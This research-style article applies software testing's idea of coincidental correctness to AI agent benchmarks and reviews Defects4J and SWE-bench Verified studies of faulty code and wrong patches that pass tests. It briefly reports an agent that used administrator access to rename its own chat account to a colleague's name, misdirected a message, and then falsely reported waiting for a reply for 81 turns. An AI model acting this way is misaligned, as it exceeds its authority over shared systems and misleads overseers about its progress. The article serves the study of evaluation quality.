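# Coincidental correctness in AI agent benchmarks

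## How a faulty run can give a correct result

Software testers use the term "coincidental correctness" for a run in which a program executes a fault, meaning a defect in its code, and still gives the correct output. The test passes, and the fault goes unnoticed until a different input or a later change to the code exposes it. The same thing can happen when researchers test AI agents. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, choosing an action, such as running a command or sending a message, and reading the result before choosing the next one. The record of its actions and observations in one attempt is called a trajectory.

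An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks, each with an environment to act in and a test oracle, which decides whether a run passed. The oracle may be a test suite, a comparison between two states of a database, a set of rules or a judge. One task in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software firm, requires the agent to ask a colleague named Alex Turner over the company chat where a code repository is, then clone (copy) it and start a server. A run at such a task can take a hundred actions. Most benchmarks grade the run with an outcome check, an oracle that covers only the final answer, product or state. For this task, an outcome check might cover only whether the repository is in place and the server is up. A process check also covers the trajectory, the steps the agent took along the way.

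An outcome check can pass a run that went wrong in the middle. Papers on agents mostly use their own terms for this, but software testers have studied the equivalent in programs for more than forty years and can say fairly exactly when it happens.

### Reachability, infection and propagation

Timothy Budd first used the term "coincidental correctness" in his 1980 doctoral dissertation on mutation analysis, a technique in which testers make small deliberate changes to a program and count how many the tests catch. According to Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, Budd meant "mutations that produce the correct answer even though they are not correct". Marick used it in 1991 for cases that break the assumption that a fault with a detectable effect at its own location will also affect the output. In 1995 Laski and colleagues altered the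 internal state of programs in mid-run and checked whether the output was still correct, which they called error masking. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, found several terms in use for closely related ideas, and single terms in use with different meanings.

In *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, Voas (1990) set out three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a program to fail: execution must reach the fault, the fault must make the program's internal data incorrect, and the incorrect data must eventually cause incorrect output. Voas built on the work of his supervisor, Larry Morell, who had already formulated versions of the second and third conditions. In their testing textbook, Ammann and Offutt call the three conditions reachability, infection and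 propagation.

Abou Assi and colleagues sort test runs by how far each run gets along this chain. They use a well-known teaching example, a function that should return the median of three numbers x, y and z but has a fault in one branch, which stores y instead of x.

- With the input 5, 3, 4, execution never enters that branch. This is a true passing run.
- With 3, 3, 5, execution enters the branch and stores the wrong variable, but x and y are both 3, so the stored value is right. Here the run reaches the fault and no infection follows, which is weak coincidental correctness.
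- With 2, 1, 3, the function returns 1 instead of 2. All three conditions hold and the run fails.

In the remaining case, called strong coincidental correctness or failed error propagation, the fault corrupts the state but the corruption never reaches the output. Jahangirova and colleagues illustrate it with a short function. Its first line should add 2 to the input x, but the programmer wrote 3 * x. If the result is above zero, a later line replaces it with x % 4, the remainder on division by 4. The function then returns x.

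| Input | After the faulty line | After the correct line | Faulty program returns | Correct program returns | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 2 | fails |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 | passes |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | passes |

The faulty program computes 3x where the correct one computes x + 2, and both then take the remainder on division by 4. Input 4 exposes the fault, because 12 and 6 leave different remainders. With input 5, the faulty program has 15 after the first line instead of 7, but both numbers leave a remainder of 3. The two programs then hold the same value, and no later check can tell them apart. Input 1 is a weak case, since 3x and x + 2 both equal 3 before the division. For positive inputs, 3x and x + 2 leave the same remainder exactly when x is odd, so a tester who tried only positive odd numbers would see every test pass.

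The position of the check matters as much as the choice of input. An assertion directly after the faulty line, requiring x to be 2 more than the input, would catch the 15. Jahangirova and colleagues consider the opposite change, in which the function returns only whether x is at least zero. Then even input 4 passes, because 0 and 2 both meet that condition. The value inside the function is still wrong when it ends. So it makes little sense to call a program coincidentally correct without naming the input and the place of the check.

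### Why errors disappear

The line x % 4 discards information. It maps every positive whole number to one of four remainders. Both 15 and 7 give 3, so the original number can't be recovered from the remainder alone. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, measure this loss with the domain-to-range ratio, which is the number of possible inputs to an operation divided by the number of possible outputs. As the ratio rises, more inputs must share an output, so a wrong value is more likely to produce the same output as the right one. Among single operations, they identify a mod b, with a much larger than b, as one that needs special care.

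Abou Assi and colleagues show the effect with three snippets of code, each of which takes a value of x from 1 to 5 and computes y. Suppose a fault has wrongly set x to 4. The first snippet has a different output for each of its five inputs, a ratio of inputs to outputs of 5/5, or 1, so the wrong x always gives a wrong y. The second has three outputs (5/3, or about 1.67). Both 1 and 4 give y = 1, so y is still correct if x should have been 1. The third has only two outputs (5/2, or 2.5), and 3, 4 and 5 all give y = 1, so y is still correct if x should have been 3 or 5.

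The ratio is a rough guide because it counts possible values and ignores how often each one occurs. In Voas's example, a program outputs x*y and y is almost always zero, so nearly any error in x disappears. Al-Khanjari and Woodward (2003), in *Investigating the Partial Relationship Between Testability and the Dynamic Range-to-Domain Ratio*, measured the inverse of the ratio on running programs and compared it with how readily tests would reveal faults. They found a strong relationship for some programs and a weak one for others.

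A later measure, squeeziness, takes the probabilities into account. It is the entropy of a program's inputs minus the entropy of its outputs, where entropy is the amount of uncertainty in bits:

Sq = H(I) − H(O)

*An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability* (Patel, Hierons and Clark, 2022) calculates how much information is lost by a program that multiplies two dice rolls. The 36 equally likely rolls have an entropy of 5.17 bits and the 18 possible products have 4.04, so the multiplication loses 1.13 bits. In experiments on 18 C programs with artificial faults, the proportion of entropy that a program lost had a rank correlation of just over 0.77 with the probability that an incorrect internal state would fail to affect the output.

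A pass/fail verdict on an agent is an extreme case of such loss. *CausalFlow* (2026), which presents a method for repairing failed agent runs, models a run as a sequence of steps that yields an output, and the verdict as a function that turns this output into 0 or 1. Information is lost at both stages, because many trajectories end in the same output and many outputs receive the same verdict. The verdict carries at most one bit, however long the trajectory. An ordinary unit test also ends in a single bit, but its assertion typically accepts one value, such as the 3 above. An agent's oracle often has to accept many end states, since there is more than one good way to repair a program or answer a customer, and an agent can reach each end state by an enormous number of routes. Faults therefore have many ways to go undetected, but how many actually do depends on how agents behave in practice.

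### From programs to agents

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply the engineers' chain of fault, error and failure to agents. In their terms, a fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in state (what testers call an infected state), and a failure is a violation of the specification. The state of an agent's run is wider than that of a small program. It includes the agent's plans, its beliefs about the task, and the environment (files, databases, accounts and messages to other people). A faulty step corresponds to the program's faulty line, a corrupted belief or environment to the wrong variable, and the end state that the oracle grades to the output.

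One example is a run of the Alex Turner task in which the agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". Then it sent a question addressed to Alex to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The rename put a false entry into a shared system, and the misdirected message left the agent wrongly believing that Alex had the question. The agent never cloned the repository, and the run failed. If the colleague who received the message had known the repository's location and replied with it, the agent could have cloned the repository and started the server. An outcome check on those two steps would then have passed the run, even though the account still had the wrong name.

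Wang and colleagues distinguish task completion from policy-compliant completion. Task completion means that the final state satisfies the goal. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action lie within the agent's authority and that certain conditions, called the task's invariants, hold wherever they apply. An outcome check that tests only the goal measures task completion, so it can pass a run in which the agent exceeded its authority or violated an invariant.

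The weak and strong forms of coincidental correctness also apply to agents. In the weak form, the agent takes a faulty step that corrupts nothing, such as guessing where a file is instead of looking, and guessing right. In the strong form, the faulty step causes an error that does not reach the result, as when an agent misreads a log, forms a false belief about the cause of a bug and still writes the right patch.

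The analogy with programs is weaker when a tester has to choose what to compare a run with. In a program, infection is a difference between the actual state and the state of the corrected program at the same point. Winter et al. (2023) describe the dominant form of this comparison, in which testers compare a run with a "golden run", a record of a fault-free execution. This works well for deterministic programs but can give spurious results for nondeterministic ones, and agents are usually nondeterministic. The same model on the same task may open files in a different order or choose a different repair, and two faultless trajectories may share almost no steps, so a departure from a good run is not in itself a sign of a fault. Randomness also makes a pass weaker evidence that the next run will pass. The function above returns 3 for input 5 every time, but an agent that guessed the right file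 today may guess the wrong one tomorrow on the same task.

Agents can also notice their own errors. The operation x % 4 removes a wrong value without detecting it, but an agent may read an error message, see that its assumption was false and revise it. Its result is then correct for a good reason, so it is not coincidental. Wang and colleagues accept that a malformed tool call can be a recovered error, but they class an unauthorised disclosure of data as a safety failure whatever the final answer. A language model annotated 95 failed runs for them and found no response that removed the corrupted state behind the failure. These data give only a partial view of how often repair works, because runs in which the agents repaired everything that mattered would tend to succeed and so be missing from the sample. The agents did repair some errors in the failed runs. In 11 runs, the annotator placed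 the origin of the failure later than the step that human labellers had marked as decisive, mostly because the marked step was a real error that the agents went on to fix.

The largest difficulty is probably defining "fault". In the small function, everyone can agree that 2 + x is right and 3 * x is wrong, but a step in a trajectory seldom has a corrected version to compare it with. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which deals with finding the step that made a team of agents fail, assumes an oracle that supplies the ideal action at every step. It defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success. This definition is workable for failed runs but cannot apply to a run that passed, because there is no failure to reverse. A fault in a passing run must be judged by a standard that does not depend on the outcome, such as written rules, limits on the agent's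 authority, or a requirement that its claims rest on something it observed. If a benchmark states such rules, "fault" means nearly what it means for a program, and the testers' concept fits well. Coincidental correctness is only an analogy when the sole complaint is that a reviewer finds the route clumsy.

### Wrong products and faulty routes

A flawed pass is a run that the benchmark counts as solved even though its product or trajectory contains a fault. This definition covers two situations that need different remedies.

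In a false pass, the final product is wrong or incomplete. A coding agent may submit a patch that mishandles some inputs, for example, and pass because the test suite doesn't include those inputs. To account for such cases, Ammann and Offutt later added a fourth condition to their model, which requires the oracle to observe part of the incorrect final state. Abou Assi and colleagues saw no need for this condition in their study because they relied on the oracle to decide what was correct, and they would class a false pass as strong coincidental correctness. For agents, false passes are worth distinguishing from other coincidentally correct runs because the recipient gets the whole patch, including the part that no test covered, and because a better test suite could have turned the pass into a failure.

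The other situation is a correct product reached by a faulty route, as with the lucky guess about the file. This is the closest to the testers' original concept, and even a thorough test of the product will not catch it, because the product is correct. *trajectory-judge* (2026) applies this distinction using two LLM judges, language models that decide whether a customer-support agent's work is acceptable. One judge receives only the goal and the final answer, while the other receives every thought, tool call and observation, along with the instruction that "a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure". Its list of faults includes making a claim in the reply that no observation supports. Such a claim may well be true, and a judge given only the reply often cannot detect that the agent made it up.

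Wang and colleagues annotated 96 runs, all from public collections of failures, and one happened to have a correct final answer despite a purely procedural failure. They kept the record but left the run out of their outcome statistics, which is reasonable in a study of failures. This also means that their figures can't be used to estimate how many passing runs are flawed, which would require reading the runs that passed.

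## Real bugs in Java programs: how often errors disappear before the output

Small functions like the ones above show that an error can disappear, but not how often this happens in real software. Two groups of researchers measured this on Defects4J, a collection of 395 real bugs from six open-source Java projects, with the faulty code, the developers' fix and a test suite for each bug. Abou Assi and colleagues found 38 strongly coincidentally correct tests for every failing test. Jahangirova and colleagues executed faulty code from the same collection more than a quarter of a million times and did not observe failed error propagation once. The two terms mean the same thing, but the results are compatible, mostly because the two groups checked for errors in different places.

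### Earlier counts

Most of the earlier figures came from small programs in which researchers had planted the faults. Wes Masri and colleagues (2009) used 148 faulty versions of ten Java programs. Of these, 132 were versions of seven programs in the Siemens benchmark, and the rest were versions of NanoXML, a small XML parser. Of the 19,873 test cases, 15.7% were strongly coincidentally correct and 56.4% weakly so. The share of strong cases ranged from zero in 41 versions to more than 60% in 20 others.

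Jahangirova and colleagues list eight earlier studies with rates from 4.9% to 78%. The highest comes from Daran and Thévenod-Fosse (1996), who examined 12 real faults in a 1,000-line C program. Only one other study used real faults, also from a single C program, and four of the eight used the Siemens programs. The studies also differ in whether they count passing runs in which the fault never corrupted the program's state.

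### Checkers at the site of the bug

Abou Assi and colleagues wanted to know whether the effect was also common in larger programs with real bugs. They kept the developers' tests and inserted two pieces of code, called checkers, at each bug. The weak checker is a print statement that runs whenever execution reaches the bug. The strong checker computes what the corrected code would have produced at that point and prints a message if the actual value is different.

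One of their examples is bug 40 in Commons Lang, a library for handling text and other basic data. The faulty method should report whether one string contains another, ignoring capitalization. It converts both strings to capitals and then searches, while the fixed version compares them character by character. The two versions agree for most text, and both find "world" in "Hello World". But Java's conversion turns the German letter ß into SS, so the faulty method finds "ss" in "Maß" and the fixed one doesn't.

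The strong checker for this bug runs the entire loop from the fix on the same two strings and compares its answer with the buggy method's. A passing test that searches "Hello World" triggers only the weak checker, so it counts as weak coincidental correctness. A test that searches "Maß" for "ss" triggers both checkers. If it still passes because the calling code ignores the answer, it counts as strong coincidental correctness.

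Eleven undergraduates wrote the checkers, and two of the researchers validated each one. The students were chosen from a class of 24 for the quality of their first attempts. The researchers concede that some strong checkers may be wrong, especially where the bug is missing code and there is no faulty value to compare.

Across all six projects they counted 930 failing tests, 35,466 strong cases and 56,274 weak ones, or 38.1 strong and 60.5 weak cases per failing test. They preferred these ratios because they expected the ratios to predict the harm to fault localisation. Strong cases make up only 2.3% of all tests and weak cases 3.6%, since most tests in a large project never run the method with the bug. Among the tests that run it, 30% are strong cases and 47% are weak.

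The ratios depend heavily on one project, Closure Compiler, which rewrites JavaScript files to make them smaller. It accounts for almost nine in ten of the tests that enter a faulty method, and it has 89.3 strong cases per failing test. Without it, the overall ratios fall to 7.2 strong and 8.3 weak cases per failing test. The share of strong cases among tests that enter the faulty method is more reliable, because it hardly changes when Closure Compiler is left out (31% instead of 30%). A later count also casts doubt on the ratios. In *From Sparse to Structured*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) found about 12 coincidentally correct tests (strong or weak) per failing test, while Abou Assi and colleagues had found almost 99. The later study used 333,018 tests from Defects4J, and the earlier one used about 1.5 million.

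Defects4J doesn't label its tests as unit tests, which exercise one small piece of code, or system tests, which run the whole program. Abou Assi and colleagues therefore ranked the tests by how many methods each one executes. The average ranges from 9 methods in Commons Lang to 734 in Closure. Coincidental correctness became more common as this number rose, although they call the trend across the six projects "not very strong". In cases of strong coincidental correctness, execution also tended to pass through more statements between the infection and the output than in failing tests. These included more conditionals and remainder operations, which tend to discard information. The difference was clear in four projects and weak in Closure and Joda-Time.

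They also looked at where the errors disappear. For nine faulty versions of NanoXML and JTidy, an HTML checker, they compared the values of variables in the faulty and the corrected function when each one returned. In all 464 strong cases the values still differed at that point. The errors vanished afterwards, either in other code or when the program discarded the function's local variables.

### The same input through faulty and fixed code

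Jahangirova and colleagues generated their own inputs by extending EvoSuite, a tool that automatically writes tests for Java code, to execute the faulty lines of each bug about 1,000 times in different ways. They then ran every input through both the faulty and the fixed version of the method and compared the two versions' states during execution.

This requires matching points in the two versions, which is difficult when a fix adds or removes lines. The researchers represented each version as a syntax tree and calculated the minimal series of edits that would turn one tree into the other. Statements that the edits keep or change have counterparts in the other version, so the researchers recorded the state after each of them. They skipped added and deleted statements, and everything inside loops, where it is hard to define what the state should be.

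An error can then disappear at three stages. It may be gone by the time the method returns, it may remain at the return statement but only in a variable that nothing outside the method can read, or it may leave the method and disappear before the program produces its output. The researchers treated the first two as failures to propagate at the unit level and looked for the third only in runs of a complete program.

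The unit-level data cover 258,372 executions of 329 methods. In 53.8% of these, the fault had an effect that was visible outside the method. In the other 46.2%, the states never differed at any recorded point, so these are weak cases of coincidental correctness. No execution had a corrupted state without a visible effect outside the method.

The fixes suggest why errors often reached the output. In 35% of the methods, the developers had changed a return statement or added a condition that immediately returns or raises an error, so the fault directly affects the result. In 13% of the bugs, the code after the fault always carries a wrong value to the output. In bug 65 of Commons Math, for example, the method multiplies by a weight where it should divide, adds the result to a running total and returns the total. The researchers suspect that Java's style also contributes, because it encourages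 programmers to write small methods, in which information is less likely to be lost.

They calculate with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. This bound is too optimistic for other bugs because it treats the executions as independent, when on average almost 800 of them come from the same method. The sample also lacks bug 1 in Closure, because EvoSuite could not generate any tests for it. When the researchers later ran the whole compiler, this bug did produce errors that disappeared inside the faulty method.

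Artificial faults behaved differently from real bugs. The researchers took a sample of the corrected methods and made mutants, the slightly altered copies used in mutation analysis. In 3.7% of 889,375 executions, the change corrupted the state without any visible effect outside the method. More than three quarters of these cases came from Commons Math, and three of the six projects had none. Most earlier studies relied on mutants or planted faults, so their rates may be a poor guide to how real bugs behave in small units.

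The researchers could use only Closure, a JavaScript compiler, at the system level, because the other five projects are libraries and don't run by themselves. They ran its faulty and fixed versions on thousands of JavaScript files from popular projects and compared the output. In 60 of the 528 executions that reached a fault (11.4%), the fault corrupted the program's state but didn't change the output file.

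This figure comes from very few bugs. The researchers had 132 Closure bugs available, but their files reached the faulty code of only 22. Errors disappeared in four of those, and bug 8 accounted for 41 of the 60 cases. Without that bug, the rate would be 5.8%. The evidence on where the errors disappeared is more consistent. In 52 of the 60 cases, the error left the faulty method and disappeared later, as it had in JTidy and NanoXML. In the other eight, all from bug 1, it disappeared inside the method.

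### Why the results are compatible

A ratio of 38.1 to 1 and a rate of 0% have different denominators, the number of failing tests in one case and the number of executions in the other. Both groups' counts can be converted into shares of the runs that executed the fault:

| Runs that executed the fault | Error visible at the check | State not corrupted (weak) | State corrupted, error not visible at the check (strong) |
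|---|---|---|---|
| Abou Assi and colleagues, all projects | 1% | 61% | 38% |
| The same without Closure | 6% | 50% | 44% |
| Jahangirova and colleagues, real bugs, unit level | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Mutants, unit level | 51% | 46% | 4% |
| Real bugs in Closure, system level | 80% | 8% | 11% |

The conversion doesn't settle the matter, since 38% and 0% are still far apart.

Some of the remaining difference comes from the choice of tests. A bug stays in a project as long as the tests that execute it keep passing, so a suite from the project's own history probably consists mostly of tests that already passed with the bug present. This would explain why so few of the developers' tests fail. For some Defects4J bugs, developers had modified the failing tests after someone reported the bug, so even those tests contain knowledge of it (*Back to the Future!*, 2023). EvoSuite's inputs have no such history,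 because the tool generated them to execute the faulty lines.

The definition of output probably matters more. Suppose a test calls a larger operation that calls the string search from Commons Lang, gets the wrong answer about "Maß" and ignores it. Jahangirova and colleagues define unit-level output as whatever leaves the faulty method, so the wrong answer is a visible error. Abou Assi and colleagues define output as what the developers' assertions check at the end of the test. Those assertions pass, so the same run counts as strong coincidental correctness.

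A test can also pass while an error is still visible, because no assertion checks for it. *Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) gives the example of a subscription account with 10 units of money in its wallet. A method charges the monthly fee of 10 and activates the membership. A mutant changes one comparison from "less than zero" to "less than or equal to zero", so the program cancels the membership when it finds the wallet empty. The test checks that the fee was charged and that the wallet is empty, but not that the membership is active, so it passes even though the customer has paid and has no membership.

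Du and colleagues measured how often errors disappear by following 43,577 mutants through 1.1 million test runs in ten Java projects. They compared states when the mutated method ended and again when the test ended. When a mutant had corrupted the state, the test could still access the corruption at the end in 85% to 93% of runs, depending on the project. But only 60% to 95% of the runs with accessible corruption failed in nine of the projects, and only about 29% failed in the tenth, a library for reading command-line input. In this experiment, then, missing assertions often left more errors undetected than lossy code did.

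Their follow-up, *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024), examined the mutants that had survived every test. For 5,504 of the 13,484 (41%), at least one existing test could already access the wrong value and needed only another assertion to detect it. The proportion ranged from 19% to 84% across projects.

Mutants are not real bugs, as the unit-level comparison showed, but the test suites in Defects4J have similar gaps. In *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026), researchers tried to "repair" each of 655 bugs from a newer version of Defects4J by deleting a single statement. For 69 bugs, the resulting program passed all the tests, but the developers had fixed only 10 of those by deletion alone. One of the 69 is in Commons CLI, a library for command-line options, where no test checks whether the code inside a certain condition works.

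The 35,466 strong cases thus include both errors that disappeared and errors that the assertions didn't cover. They show how often tests pass despite a corrupted state, but not how often a program removes the corruption. The unit-level result of 0% is better evidence of how often programs do that, within the limits of its sample.

### Where to check

Jahangirova and colleagues see little benefit in assertions about the internal state of a small unit of code, because a real fault that corrupts the state tends to be visible when the method returns. They advise developers to strengthen the checks on the output instead. For a whole system, they recommend also checking intermediate steps and testing subsystems separately before combining them. They admit that checking intermediate steps is difficult in practice, since system testers usually treat the program as a black box.

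The advice for units assumes that the checks on the result are complete, but the subscription test checked only results and still missed the cancelled membership. The advice for systems is plausible because every further operation can lose information, but the direct evidence from real bugs is limited to those four bugs in one compiler. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, demonstrated an extreme case of this loss by inserting random values almost ten million times into deeply nested programs produced by simulated evolution. The test output stayed the same in 99.7% of cases. The effect of a disturbance shrank exponentially with depth, to between e^(−d/3) and e^(−d/5) of its original size after d levels of nesting, so ten levels would leave between 4% and 14% of it. Human programmers don't write code like this, so these figures don't apply to ordinary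 software.

None of these researchers tested AI agents, so applying their results to agents is an inference. A single tool call, such as reading a file, is comparable to a unit because it is short and a tester can compare its actual output with the expected output. A complete agent task looks more like a run of the whole compiler. It links dozens of calls, each depending on earlier ones, and benchmarks usually grade it at the end. Many of the steps discard information, as when an agent reads a thousand lines of logs only to decide which file to edit.

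If the comparison holds, the advice to check intermediate steps applies to agents too. The 11.4% figure does not carry over, since compilers and language models go wrong in different ways. A method's local variables disappear when it returns, but a database record that an agent changed or a message it sent to a customer normally remains after the agent has finished. A more complete outcome check could find an error of this kind, such as the cancelled membership. If the agent had a false belief but never acted on it in the environment, only the trajectory can contain evidence of it.

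## SWE-bench Verified: wrong patches that pass the tests

Coding agents write programs, so the concepts from software testing apply directly to their work. The best-studied example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, a bug report or request that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it submits a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. Two groups re-examined large numbers of passing patches. One estimated that about 11% were wrong, and the other about 20%. The estimates differ partly because it is often unclear what a correct patch has to do.

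### How the benchmark grades a patch

The tests come from the developers' pull request, the package of changes that originally fixed the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and check that unrelated functions still work. The agent sees neither set, and its patch has to pass every test in both.

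Developers write such tests to confirm that their own fix works. They tend to choose inputs that the old code got wrong and have little reason to guard against mistakes that only a different fix could contain. The benchmark also runs only the test files that the developers changed in the pull request, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that the project tests in another file. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) identifies this as a flaw.

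Human review did not solve the problem of wrong patches passing the tests. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three software engineers screened each of 1,699 tasks from the larger original benchmark. They looked mainly for vague issue descriptions and tests that reject correct fixes. Tests that accept wrong fixes are harder to spot because the reviewer first has to think of the wrong fix.

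Researchers in automated program repair had the same problem about a decade earlier. Their tools generated many candidate patches and kept one that passed the tests, which they called a "plausible" patch. Martinez and colleagues examined 84 plausible patches for Defects4J bugs and found only 11 correct, according to Wang, Pradel and Liu. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Long and Rinard, who found that plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. These rates may not apply to agents on SWE-bench Verified, because the repair tools used the tests to guide their search and the agents can't see the hidden tests. But agents often write their own tests, which can contain the same misunderstanding as the patch. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that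 passed model-written tests failed the hidden ones.

### A password that happens to be text

In the task django-10973, an agent must change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line client. The new code should put the password in the environment variable PGPASSWORD and start the client with Python's subprocess.run. That function accepts only text as the value of an environment variable, so the developer's fix converts the password with str(passwd). In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 agent patches that omit the conversion. All 25 passed because the only password in the benchmark's test is "secret", which is already text.

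| Password in the test | Developer's fix stores | Agent's patch stores | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "secret" (text) | "secret" | "secret" | passes |
| 123456 (number) | "123456" (text) | 123456 (number) | fails |

When the input is "secret", execution reaches the fault but the program state stays correct, because converting text to text changes nothing. This is weak coincidental correctness, so only a different input, such as the number 123456, can expose the fault.

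*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar fault in a patch for the plotting library seaborn. The issue asks that a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its inputs x and y. The patch removes the missing values from each input separately and raises an error if the two then differ in length. In the developers' test, both inputs have missing values, and the lengths still match after these are removed. If only x has missing values, the function stops with an error.

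Yu, Cao and colleagues call cases like the password one "semantic blind spots" and contrast them with coverage gaps, in which the tests never execute the code in question. Wang, Pradel and Liu found a coverage gap in sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The patch contains code to catch an error type called SympifyError, but nothing in the file defines that name. Python looks up the name only when an error occurs at that point, and no test causes one. The patch is a false pass, but none of the test runs is coincidentally correct, because none reached the fault. A coverage tool, which records the lines that tests execute, would reveal this gap, but it would report the defective line in the Django case as tested.

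The Django case also shows that a fault can be debatable. As Yu, Cao and colleagues summarize it, the issue covers only the new way of passing the password and doesn't mention numbers. The requirement to handle numeric passwords follows from what subprocess.run accepts and from the developer's fix, which the agent never saw. A reviewer who thinks nobody should configure a password as a number could reasonably call the 25 patches correct.

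### PatchDiff: comparing a patch with the developer's fix

Wang, Pradel and Liu examined all 877 passing patches from three agents, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. They first ran every test file in each project instead of only the files from the pull request, and found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests in the other files. One patch changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, which made the output incompatible with the existing decoding function.

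They built PatchDiff, a tool for differential testing, to find faults that the developers' tests miss. Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares their behavior. Here, one version contains the agent's patch and the other contains the developer's fix. PatchDiff traces which functions the existing tests call on the way to the changed code and selects up to ten closest to the change. For each one, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff then runs each test 20 times on both versions and removes tests with unreliable results.

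One difference PatchDiff found concerns points in sympy. A user had reported that creating an ordinary point with the `evaluate` setting off produced the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The developer corrected the faulty check for imaginary numbers, while CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever `evaluate` is off. For ordinary points, skipping the check has the same effect as passing it, so CodeStory's patch passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff's test creates a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the developer's version rejects and CodeStory's accepts.

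PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), including 215 that running all the developers' tests had not exposed. A difference is not necessarily an error. One of the researchers examined a sample of 77 of these patches, consulting a second in doubtful cases, and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. The other 51 remained undecided because the issue didn't specify which behavior the user wanted. In one such case, the plotting library matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file, and the issue left open whether a figure's link to its drawing surface should be available after loading. The agent's patch fixes the problem by discarding the link, which is common practice, while the developer's fix keeps it.

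From this sample, the researchers estimated that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points. They applied the sample's rate of 22 wrong patches in 77 to all 260 patches with a difference, which gives about 74, and added 23 that only the developers' tests had caught. This counts the 51 undecided patches in the sample as acceptable. If all 51 were wrong, the estimate would be about 31%.

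### How SWE-ABS strengthens the tests

PatchDiff tests one patch at a time, but a benchmark needs tests that work for any patch, including those of future agents. UTBoost was an early attempt to add such tests. Yu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task, compared the results of the agents' patches with those of the developers' fixes, and reviewed the differences by hand. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, and on those tasks 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong. They also found that the benchmark had passed 79 faulty patches because the program that reads the test logs sometimes misread them, for example when a test's name and result were on separate lines.

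UTBoost's tests had less effect on newer agents. Yu, Cao and colleagues ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, taken from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. In all, 105 patches failed, from only 10 tasks (2%). The researchers' own method, SWE-ABS, has two stages.

The first stage deals with coverage gaps. A language model, GPT-5 in the main experiment, receives the issue, the developer's fix and the original tests, and writes additional tests for unusual cases. It then reviews these tests for details specific to the developer's fix. For example, one test for the astronomy library astropy required the exact wording of an error message, and the revised test checks only for essential elements such as column names.

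The next step is program slicing, which finds the lines of code connected to a change. The slicer starts from the changed lines and moves backward to the lines that set the variables used there, and forward to the lines that use the results. It stays within the same function or class to keep the slice small. A coverage tool measures what fraction of the slice the tests execute, and the model writes more tests for the lines they miss.

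Execution alone would not expose the missing str(), so the second stage looks for semantic blind spots. A model writes up to two mutants for each task. Here, a mutant is a complete alternative patch meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. For example, one astropy task requires the program to recognize the marker "NO" in a data file regardless of capitalization. The mutant recognizes "NO" and "no", the only two forms in the original tests, but not "No".

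A majority of three language-model votes then determines whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the developer's fix. If a mutant behaves differently but passes the tests from the first stage, the model writes a test that rejects it. If a mutant behaves the same but fails a test, that test must be too strict, so the model loosens it.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.78%). In 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one patch that had passed now failed. The agents' scores fell by 14.56 percentage points on average. The leader, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and lost first place to an agent that scored 65.40%. Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error and found 47 with wrong logic and 35 with incomplete fixes. In one Django task, a button for saving a copy of a record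 should appear for users who may add records, but the agent's patch shows it only to users who may also change them.

The model's initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 tasks. Slicing and coverage raised this to 198, and the mutants to 251. This suggests that executing more of the relevant code does little by itself to expose wrong patches, though the initial tests may already have closed many of the coverage gaps.

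### Whether the rejected patches are really wrong

Stricter tests always reject at least as many patches, so the number of rejections doesn't show whether the new tests are good. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 tasks with tests that required something specific to the developer's fix. One of these fixes, in the testing tool pytest, shortens a displayed value to 42 characters. The developer chose that length arbitrarily, but the new test required it.

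The researchers revised or removed such tests, and the 19.78% figure comes from the corrected suites. Their more cautious count, which excludes the 53 tasks, has 1,683 rejected patches (15.2% of the total) and an average score drop of 11.22 points. The researchers call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is the proportion of tasks with a bad test. The proportion of rejected patches that are valid remains unknown. It can't be determined from the analysis of 100 rejected patches, because the researchers sorted them by type of error and published no category for valid ones.

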